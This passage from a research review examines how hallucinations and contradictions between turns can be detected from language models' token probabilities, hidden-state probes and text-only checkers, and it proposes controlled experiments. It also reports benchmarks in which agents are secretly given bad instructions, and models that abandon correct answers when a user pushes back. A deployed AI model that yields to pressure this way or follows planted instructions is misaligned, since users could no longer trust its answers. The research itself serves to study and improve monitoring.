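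The best measure was entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token before it picks one. It gave an AUROC of almost 0.8 for the first token of a span and only slightly above 0.5 for later ones. The median span was six to eight tokens long. Marfurt and Henderson found the same pattern in BART's uncertainty.

This makes averaging work even worse than you would expect from the number of wrong tokens. In the example with response-level noise, seven equally suspicious tokens would give an AUROC of 0.67. If only the first stands out, the AUROC falls to 0.53, the same as for a one-token error.

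Liu, Wan and colleagues found a similar drop in probability in an older experiment, reported in *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (2023). They ran Flan-T5, a model from 2022, over summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. The first hallucinated token had an average probability of about 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for tokens that were not hallucinated. Individual values varied widely, partly because the annotations were noisy and some of the older summaries contained unnatural phrases. Flan-T5 had not written the summaries, so the drop does not show that the model that wrote them also gave those tokens low probability.

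Liu and colleagues used the drop to prevent errors. When the probability of the next token falls below a threshold, their method deletes the previous token and tries another. For example, if the source text mentions no place, the model cannot faithfully continue "I live in", so the method can back up and write "I live with my dog" instead. With Flan-T5 on CNN/DailyMail, this raised an automatic faithfulness score from 0.840 to 0.869. A second version also checks whether a proposed token resembles any token in the source. That check would not help with the "11", because it appears in the article.

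These results are encouraging for one-word errors, because the only token is also the first. But a high-entropy token can be correct. The entropy after "six to", like the lookback ratio, is the same whether the model then writes "nine" or "11". Snel and Oh compared first hallucinated tokens with non-hallucinated tokens in general, many of which are easy to predict. A harder test would compare them with the first tokens of correct names and numbers, where the model also has several plausible options.

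Snel and Oh studied probabilities, but they suspect that hidden states would show the effect more strongly. They also combined all of RAGTruth's error types, so their results do not show whether the errors annotators classed as subtle leave a weaker sign than the evident ones. That comparison would directly test the idea that small errors leave little trace.

### How much unreliable labels can explain

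Human labels miss many small errors. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, re-examined 500 summaries that an earlier project had labelled consistent with their sources. A language model proposed errors, and the researchers confirmed errors in 128 of the summaries. Across the whole collection, this step raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. The researchers also removed 181 examples because they could not decide whether a proposed error was real.

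A short calculation shows what such mistakes can do to a detector's score. Let a be the share of outputs labelled faithful that are really hallucinated, and b the share labelled hallucinated that are really faithful. If the mislabelled outputs are otherwise typical, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(true AUROC − 0.5)

With 128 errors among 500 "consistent" summaries, a is 0.256. If b is zero, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.72. For the score to fall to 0.55, roughly what the flow signatures achieved on dialogue, a and b would have to add up to 0.83, which would make the labels close to random.

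The formula covers only mistakes in the test labels, and mistakes in the training labels can also make the detector worse. But the errors that annotators miss are probably subtle, and a detector is also likely to score them low, so mislabelling them would reduce the measured AUROC less than the formula suggests. Unreliable labels can therefore explain a moderate drop in AUROC, but it would take an extraordinary number of labelling mistakes to bring it near chance without some other cause.

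In some cases there may be no correct label. Suppose two friends discuss buying a cake and candles for Saturday, and a model's summary mentions a birthday party. The conversation makes a birthday likely, but nobody mentions one. One annotator may mark "birthday" as a hallucination while another accepts it as a sensible reading. Researchers call the birthday party a circumstantial inference, meaning a plausible conclusion that the conversation supports only indirectly. Large language models make such inferences more often than older summarization models did, and automatic detectors struggle with them.

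Answers with disputed labels may also look different inside the model. Salehmohamed and colleagues labelled each answer twice, once using a language model as judge and once by comparing it with reference answers. The two labels tended to disagree on answers that were close to a correct one but went beyond the passage. The model's hidden states varied more for these answers than for the others. The paper gives no figure for the difference, but if it is real, the answers with unreliable labels may also be the ones with unclear internal signals, which could make the two problems hard to separate.

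### Text-only detectors have the same trouble

Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, tested the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) on HaluEval. HHEM is a small classifier that compares a finished text with its source and gives the whole output one score for consistency. Such a detector should have no difficulty with small errors if they were hard to catch only because they leave weak traces in the model that wrote the text.

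| HaluEval task and method | Hallucinated outputs caught | Faithful outputs wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, HHEM | 67.2% | 13.4% | 76.9% |
| Summarization, HHEM | 32.2% | 20.6% | 55.8% |
| Summarization, HHEM on segments | 53.0–54.4% | 31.0–31.2% | 60.9–61.7% |

The researchers attribute the missed errors to the use of a single score for the whole summary, which the many correct sentences keep high, as they do LUMINA's averages. In their improved method, a language model splits the summary into segments and finds the matching passages in the source. HHEM then scores each segment, and one low score flags the summary.

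This catches many more errors but also increases false alarms by about half, as expected when a detector judges a text by its worst part. Accuracy improves by only 5 to 6 percentage points. The experiment also changed two things at once, scoring segments separately and finding the relevant passage, and the second would help on its own.

HHEM wrongly flagged more faithful summaries than faithful answers. A single score that stays too high would make HHEM miss errors, but it cannot explain these false alarms, which it should reduce. HHEM's scores seem to separate faithful from unfaithful text less well on summaries, perhaps because the sources are long articles instead of short passages.

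Peisakhovsky and colleagues gave larger models the harder task of finding and describing every error in a summary. The best of the four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67% of the errors, and 66% of its reports were correct, for an F1 of 0.67. Its F1 rose to just 0.71 when it was given only summaries that contained errors, so most of the difficulty lay in finding the errors within a summary rather than in telling which summaries had them. All four models date from 2024, and current ones may do considerably better.

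The form of the question also affected how well the models detected errors. The researchers asked each model whether a summary was consistent, and separately asked it to list all the errors, counting the summary as inconsistent if it listed any. Asking for a list gave a higher F1. With the yes-or-no question, the models raised fewer false alarms but missed many more errors. Asking for one overall judgement may therefore hide a small error much as averaging does, though these models may also have worked more carefully when asked for a list.

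The errors that all four models missed most often were true additions, such as the name of an asteroid that the article does not give. The probes of CH-Wang and colleagues, by contrast, detected extrinsic errors more easily than intrinsic ones. Peisakhovsky and colleagues suspected that the models accepted the true additions because they matched facts the models had already learned. To test this, annotators replaced each addition with a similar but false detail, such as another British city in place of London. The models had missed all of the original additions, but 88.1% of the false replacements were detected.

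The replacement is about as long as the original and sits in the same place, so the length of the error cannot explain the difference. Part of the improvement could be luck, because the researchers started from errors the models had missed, and the models might have caught some of them on a second attempt at the same text, but 88.1% is still a large change. How well an error agrees with what a reader already believes can matter more than its length.

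### Whether the task is hard for the writing model

Jeong and colleagues suggest that when a model handles a task reliably, its errors show up as clear departures from its usual behaviour. Detection was indeed worse on the tasks where their models made more errors, but those tasks also differ from the others in length, source and type of error.

Comparing models within one task removes some of these differences, and the results do not favour the explanation. On general questions, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 made the fewest errors and had the lowest AUROCs. On dialogue, Phi-3 made the most errors and had the highest AUROC. Only the summarization results fit the explanation, since Gemma 2 made the fewest errors and had the highest AUROC. This is weak evidence because there are only five models and many of the differences are small, but it gives no reason to think that a more competent model would be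 easier to monitor.

The text-only results suggest a different version of this explanation, that comparing a long article with a summary may be difficult for any reader. HHEM and the prompted models did not write the summaries they checked, so the writer's confusion could not have affected them directly.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To separate these causes, researchers could vary the size of the error while keeping the topic, source and length fixed. They could start with faithful summaries of 1,000 articles and make versions of each with 1, 3, 10 and 30 wrong tokens. Both the model that wrote the original summary and an observer would then process every version, and a probe would score each token.

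The size of an error can also mean several things, which researchers would have to vary separately. Changing "nine" to "ten" and changing "nine" to "forty" both affect one number, but the second is much further from the article. Three separate wrong words also differ from one wrong phrase of three words, especially if only the start of a phrase stands out.

| Possible cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
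| Averaging | Wrong tokens score equally high in every version, but the average for the whole summary detects only the larger errors |
| A weak trace | Minor changes score low even at the wrong token, so no way of combining tokens finds them |
| Unreliable labels | Small errors become much easier to detect, because the researchers know exactly which tokens they changed |
| A hard task | Detection is poor for errors of every size, and improves with a shorter source or a more capable model |

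With 1,000 faithful and 1,000 altered summaries, an AUROC near 0.6 would have a margin of error of about ±0.025, or less if the analysis compares versions of the same summary. That is small enough to distinguish the average's AUROC of 0.58 from the maximum's 0.75 in the illustration.

The main weakness is that edited errors are synthetic, and detectors that work on those often fail on real ones. Researchers could also use the model itself to produce a second set of summaries. They would give it the hurricane summary up to "six to", sample many continuations, and keep pairs in which the rest of the sentence is identical except that one has "nine" and the other has "11". The model would have made the error on its own. The hidden states would be identical up to that number, so any difference a probe found would have to come from the number itself or from its effect on later tokens.

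## Replies in dialogue and contradictions between turns

A summary has one fixed source, but a reply in a conversation may have to agree with a supplied fact, with what the user has said, and with what the model said several turns earlier. The term "dialogue hallucination" covers failures of all these kinds, and a detector that catches one kind may miss another.

Suppose a user is planning a weekend by the sea, and the only fact in the prompt is that the lighthouse museum closes at five. The model suggests the museum on Saturday and a boat trip on Sunday, and the user agrees. When the user asks how late the museum stays open, the model answers that it closes at six. A few turns later, the user asks what to pack, and the model recommends a warm jacket for the boat trip on Saturday.

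The closing time contradicts the supplied fact, and a checker can detect this from that fact and the reply alone. But the advice about the jacket is sensible by itself, and the supplied fact doesn't mention boats. The advice is wrong only because the boat trip is on Sunday.

### What the dialogue test sets measure

Conv-FEVER mostly tests whether a reply is consistent with the knowledge sentence. Santhanam and colleagues made its inconsistent examples in six ways. Five replace or edit the reply or the knowledge sentence. The sixth swaps a name in the earlier conversation, so the reply no longer matches what a speaker said earlier. Name swaps in the conversation and in the knowledge sentence together make up 73,178 of the 318,937 inconsistent examples, so the sixth method accounts for at most 23%. The annotators in CH-Wang and colleagues' organic test also checked replies against the knowledge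 sentence.

HaluEval's dialogue part is even more one-sided. Li and colleagues built it using three error patterns from *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems* (2023), which defines errors by comparing a reply with a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. All three patterns put a wrong name into the reply. The wrong name is very similar to the correct one in 8,330 items, dissimilar in 1,196, and refers to a different type of thing in 474. In the example about *The Dark Knight*, nobody had named the director before the model answered "Steven Spielberg", so the answer doesn't contradict any earlier turn.

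*Diving Deep* also defines a "history corrupted" error, in which a wrong name earlier in the conversation leads to another error later. HaluEval leaves this pattern out. Including it would not test for contradictions between turns, since the later reply may be consistent with the earlier mistake.

We can therefore infer little about the boat trip from the F1 of 0.94 that CH-Wang and colleagues reached on dialogue, the near-chance dialogue scores of the flow signatures, or the observers' mixed results on HaluEval dialogue. Some of the replies that ChatGPT labelled for the flow-signature study may contradict an earlier turn, but the study doesn't report separate scores for them.

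### Why the second kind is harder to detect from inside

The first difficulty is that the source is the model's own earlier reply, whereas the lookback ratio treats the source and the model's own words as separate. The earlier reply may also be wrong. For example, the model may have said that a museum closes at six when the supplied fact is that it closes at five. If it later says five, a check for contradictions between turns should flag the sentence, but a check against the supplied fact should not. If it repeats six, only the check against the supplied fact should flag it.

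A contradictory turn can also look normal on its own. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations with deliberate flaws, calls for self-contradictions that avoid obvious reversals. In its example, an assistant first calls something the "primary factor" and later "one of several factors". A model could write either phrase with high confidence.

The contradiction also involves two distant places in the text. Changing "Saturday" to "Sunday" in the jacket advice would fix it, but so would changing the original plan. A probe on the hidden state at the second "Saturday" can detect the conflict only if attention has carried information about the plan to that position and the model has compared the plan with the advice. A conversation with 20 replies from the model has 190 pairs of replies that could conflict.

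Finally, the user may have wanted the change. If the user had asked to swap the two days, the jacket advice would be right, even though it would still conflict with the original plan. *SKG-Eval* (2026), a text-only evaluation method, therefore filters out revisions the user intended before it looks for contradictions.

When a model changes its answer under pressure from a user, it may be correcting a mistake or making a new one, and the change alone isn't enough to tell which. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) repeatedly challenged models without giving them new evidence. When they told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was wrong and reworded the question, its accuracy on maths problems fell from 80.4% to 50.0%. But GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on a very hard set of questions rose by roughly two percentage points,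 from about 10%.

### Detectors that use only the text

Most work on contradictions between turns uses no hidden states. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020) set out the basic task, which is to decide whether the last utterance contradicts anything before it. One of its detectors processes the whole history as a single block. The other compares the last utterance uₙ with each earlier one and keeps the highest score:

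P(contradiction) = maxᵢ f(uᵢ, uₙ)

The pairwise detector can identify the conflicting turn, but it ignores the turns in between. If the user had asked to swap the days, the original plan and the jacket advice would still look contradictory as a pair. The detector also raises more false alarms as the conversation gets longer, because it keeps the maximum score.

*CDConv* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) labels contradictions in 12,000 Chinese conversations. Unlike HaluEval, it separates contradictions of earlier turns from contradictions within a sentence and from cases where the chatbot confuses its own role with the user's.

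More recent language models still need the conversation history to detect contradictions. *VISTA* (2025) tested them on 250 conversations in which a model had contradicted itself and 250 in which it had not. Adding the history to the method's input raised F1 by 9.3 points for GPT-4o and 61.2 points for GPT-5. F1 can be misleading here too, since one configuration caught 94.4% of the contradictions with a precision of 51.9% and scored 0.67, the same as flagging every conversation.

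*Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini, 2026) treats a task-oriented dialogue (TOD), such as a restaurant booking, as a set of constraints. The method turns each mention of a food type, area, price or number of results into a variable. A solver then checks whether the values satisfy a list of rules.

In one of their examples, the user asks for Spanish food and the system offers Beirut, a Lebanese restaurant. Beirut is in the database, so the offer agrees with the supplied facts, but it conflicts with the request. The method catches this with a rule that the two mentions must match:

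x(food requested) = x(food offered)

The system also says there are three Spanish restaurants when the database lists two, and another rule catches that error by counting the restaurants. Few other methods treat the two kinds of error separately, although in this example the system contradicts the user's words rather than its own.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Existing annotations, whole conversation | 91.6% |
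| Existing annotations, each turn separately | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o finds the variables, whole conversation | 75.9% |

The drop from 91.6% to 79.0% suggests that many of the errors are visible only across turns. But the researchers made the inconsistent conversations by changing values to break rules about the database, so the scores don't show how well the method finds conflicts that are purely between turns.

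The test set is also small, with 108 conversations, half of them inconsistent. The gap between 79.0% and 75.9% is about three conversations. Before the test, the researchers removed about 10% of the original conversations as inconsistent, partly based on the solver's own checks, which probably made the remaining ones easier for the solver. The 75.9% is the more realistic figure for new conversations, which come without annotations, and casual conversations might have no database either.

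**Finding the turn where a conversation goes wrong.** *DIALFORK* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello et al., 2026) studies "procedural hallucination", in which every sentence is plausible but the agent departs from the steps it should follow. In a simplified example, an agent says it has booked a viewing before asking which apartment the user wants to see.

To build the benchmark, the researchers had two copies of Gemma 4 play an agent and a customer. They then reran each conversation with the same random seed up to a chosen turn, where they secretly gave the agent a bad instruction. The instruction made it follow the wrong procedure, skip or repeat steps, pursue a different goal, or pursue a second goal alongside the first. This produced 16 altered versions of each of 2,134 sound conversations. In a check, 30 annotators placed the start of the bad behaviour within one turn of its true position in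 77% of cases.

The simplest detectors sort turns into types, learn which types usually follow one another in conversations without errors, and flag the first unlikely sequence. They run during the conversation, whereas the prompted language models receive it after it has finished.

| Detector | Average error, in turns | Altered conversations flagged | Sound conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
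| Sequence detectors | 1.94–2.20 | 93–95% | 12–16% |
| Five language models, conversation only | 4.50–6.48 | 72–83% | 10–30% |
| Same models, with the written procedure | 1.83–2.60 | 93–97% | 17–82% |
| Always naming the first turn | 5.64 | 100% | 100% |

Without the procedure, two of the five language models located the error less accurately than a baseline that always names the first turn. Knowing what should have happened seems to matter more than seeing the whole conversation. Errors caused by a second, competing goal were the hardest to locate, and the sequence detectors' estimates were off by about four turns on average. The agent acts on that goal only some of the time, so the first visible sign may come well after the instruction.

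DialFork doesn't test for contradictions, since an agent can skip a step without contradicting anything. Burdisso and colleagues exclude detectors that use the generator's internal signals, because the conversations might come from another system or from people. An observer model needs only the finished text, so using its hidden states would be allowed, but the paper doesn't probe them.

### A secret choice in twenty questions

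Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) test whether a model can stick to a choice it has never stated in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. One model receives ten numbers or ten named things and secretly picks one. Another model tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copy the conversation, ask the first model in the copy which item it chose, and discard the copy. Each item has an index from 0 to 9, so they can compare the probabilities of the ten possible answers.

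The study uses a side question and the probabilities of the answer tokens. It does not read hidden states, despite the word "probing" in its title.

The researchers distinguish external inconsistency, where the model's answers contradict one another, from implicit inconsistency, where the model changes its choice but all its answers fit both the old choice and the new one. In their example, the model switches from an Arctic bear to a panda, and all its answers are true of both animals.

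The table shows results for the number game. The last two rows are for versions of Qwen2.5-14B that the researchers trained further, either on the answers to the side question or to keep the answer probabilities close to their initial values.

| Model | Turns where the choice changed | Games with any change | Games with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 0% |
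| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 95% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 100% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on answers | 32% | 76% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on probabilities | 14% | 95% | 100% |

A model can change its choice without contradicting itself. GPT-4o did this in every game, so a detector that treated the change as a warning would have raised a false alarm every time. Training Qwen on answers nearly eliminated contradictions but hardly affected how often its choice changed. Training it on probabilities did the opposite. The Qwen percentages are consistent with a sample of only 21 games, and another language model judged the contradictions, but chance alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

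It is also doubtful that the models had settled on one item. The conversation doesn't record a choice, and each side question may prompt the model to pick again from the items that fit the answers so far. Luo and colleagues report that the choice does not shift in this way when the model has it in the text. The plan for the boat trip is in the text, so the jacket advice is a different kind of failure, in which the model had the information but didn't use it correctly.

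### Studies that read hidden states across turns

He and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of Gemma 3 4B to predict whether the model would change its answer to a maths question on the next turn. With the prompt "Think again", the predicted probability of a change rose from 0.50 at the start of the network to 0.89 by layer 3. With "You are wrong", it stayed between 0.50 and 0.58. These figures are the probes' predictions, so they do not show how often the probes were right. The probes predict a change before the new answer exists, but they do not predict whether the change will be an improvement.

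Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, give a reason to distrust probes trained outside the conversation. They fitted a "factuality" direction to Gemma 3 27B's hidden states, using general yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For each question, they then compared the scores of the right and wrong answers:

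margin = Σ (score of right answer − score of wrong answer)

A negative margin means the direction now ranks wrong answers above right ones. The training data included questions asked after the user had declared "opposite day" and wanted every answer reversed, to make the direction more robust.

The researchers next replayed a role-play in which a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general questions but turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers also fell, from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions and from 99% to 95% on general questions.

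In another role-play, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the factuality scores shifted back and forth with the side the model was playing. A probe applied turn by turn could therefore score two opposite claims as factual and miss the contradiction. The same happened in conversations the model had not written, so using an observer would not avoid the problem. The evidence comes from only a few conversations, most of them extreme. Lampinen and colleagues found much weaker shifts after plain stories, so an ordinary chat about what to pack may not move the direction at all.

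Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, come closest to the experiment needed to study contradictions between turns, although their work is on agents that use software tools. They had GPT-4o-mini put a mistake into one earlier turn of a conversation and left everything else unchanged, including the final turn that their probes scored, so any difference in a probe's score must come from the altered turn. After such a mistake, probes on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B lost much of their ability to recognise correct final turns, while probes on attention lost less.

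Kim and colleagues then tested cases where correctness conflicted with agreement with the conversation. Some final turns were consistent with an earlier mistake, and others were correct despite it. All three hidden-state probes had an AUROC at or below 0.5, while the attention probe's was well above 0.5. They conclude that hidden states mainly encode whether a turn fits what came before. That would be bad for an agent that needs to correct itself, but promising for detecting contradictions.

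However, the paper describes this second test inconsistently. In the main text, both kinds of final turn follow a conversation with a mistake in it, but in the appendix, the wrong ones follow a conversation without a mistake. If the appendix is right, a probe could separate the two groups just by detecting whether the earlier conversation contains a mistake.

The distance back to the mistake also seems to affect accuracy. On one of the two test sets, the hidden-state probes had an accuracy of about 0.85 to 0.90 when the mistake was in the previous turn, and 0.60 to 0.68 when it was at least seven turns back. But only the longest conversations can have a gap that large, so their length may explain part of the drop.

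None of these studies trains a probe on labelled contradictions between turns. No other published study appears to do so either, though a small one could easily have been missed.

### A test for contradictions between turns

A fair test would use matched conversations that differ in one earlier turn. With the boat trip, there are two possible plans and two possible pieces of advice:

| Earlier plan | Later advice | Verdict |
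|---|---|---|
| Museum Saturday, boat Sunday | Jacket for the boat on Saturday | Contradiction |
| Museum Saturday, boat Sunday | Jacket for the boat on Sunday | Consistent |
| Boat Saturday, museum Sunday | Jacket for the boat on Saturday | Consistent |
| Boat Saturday, museum Sunday | Jacket for the boat on Sunday | Contradiction |

All four are necessary, because with only one version of the advice a probe could succeed by recognising the plan. Let x be +1 if the plan puts the boat on Saturday and −1 if it puts it on Sunday, and let y be the same for the advice. The conversation is consistent when x and y are equal. Now take a detector that scores the two turns separately and adds the results:

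score = a·x + b·y + c

The consistent versions score c + a + b and c − a − b, and the contradictory versions score c + a − b and c − a + b. Both pairs average c, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any choice of weights. A linear probe can beat chance only if the hidden states already contain information that depends on the two turns together.

Each conversation would also need a version in which the user asks to swap the days, which reverses all four verdicts. In the other versions, a message of similar length in the same place would leave the days unchanged. A detector that compared only the plan with the advice would then be right half the time. With 250 starting conversations, the eight versions would give 1,000 contradictory and 1,000 consistent endings.

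The probe should score every turn by the model, because a useful monitor must also avoid false alarms during the talk about restaurants. Researchers could measure the effect of distance by moving the plan closer to the advice or further away while keeping the total length the same. The test topics should differ from those in training, and some contradictions should be subtle changes of emphasis like those in *RankJudge*. Running the generator, an observer and a text-only detector on the same conversations would show whether hidden states improve detection.

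The contradictory conversations that *VISTA* used would make a good second test because models produced those contradictions, whereas the edited conversations would be synthetic. An observer could process them even if the original models are no longer available.
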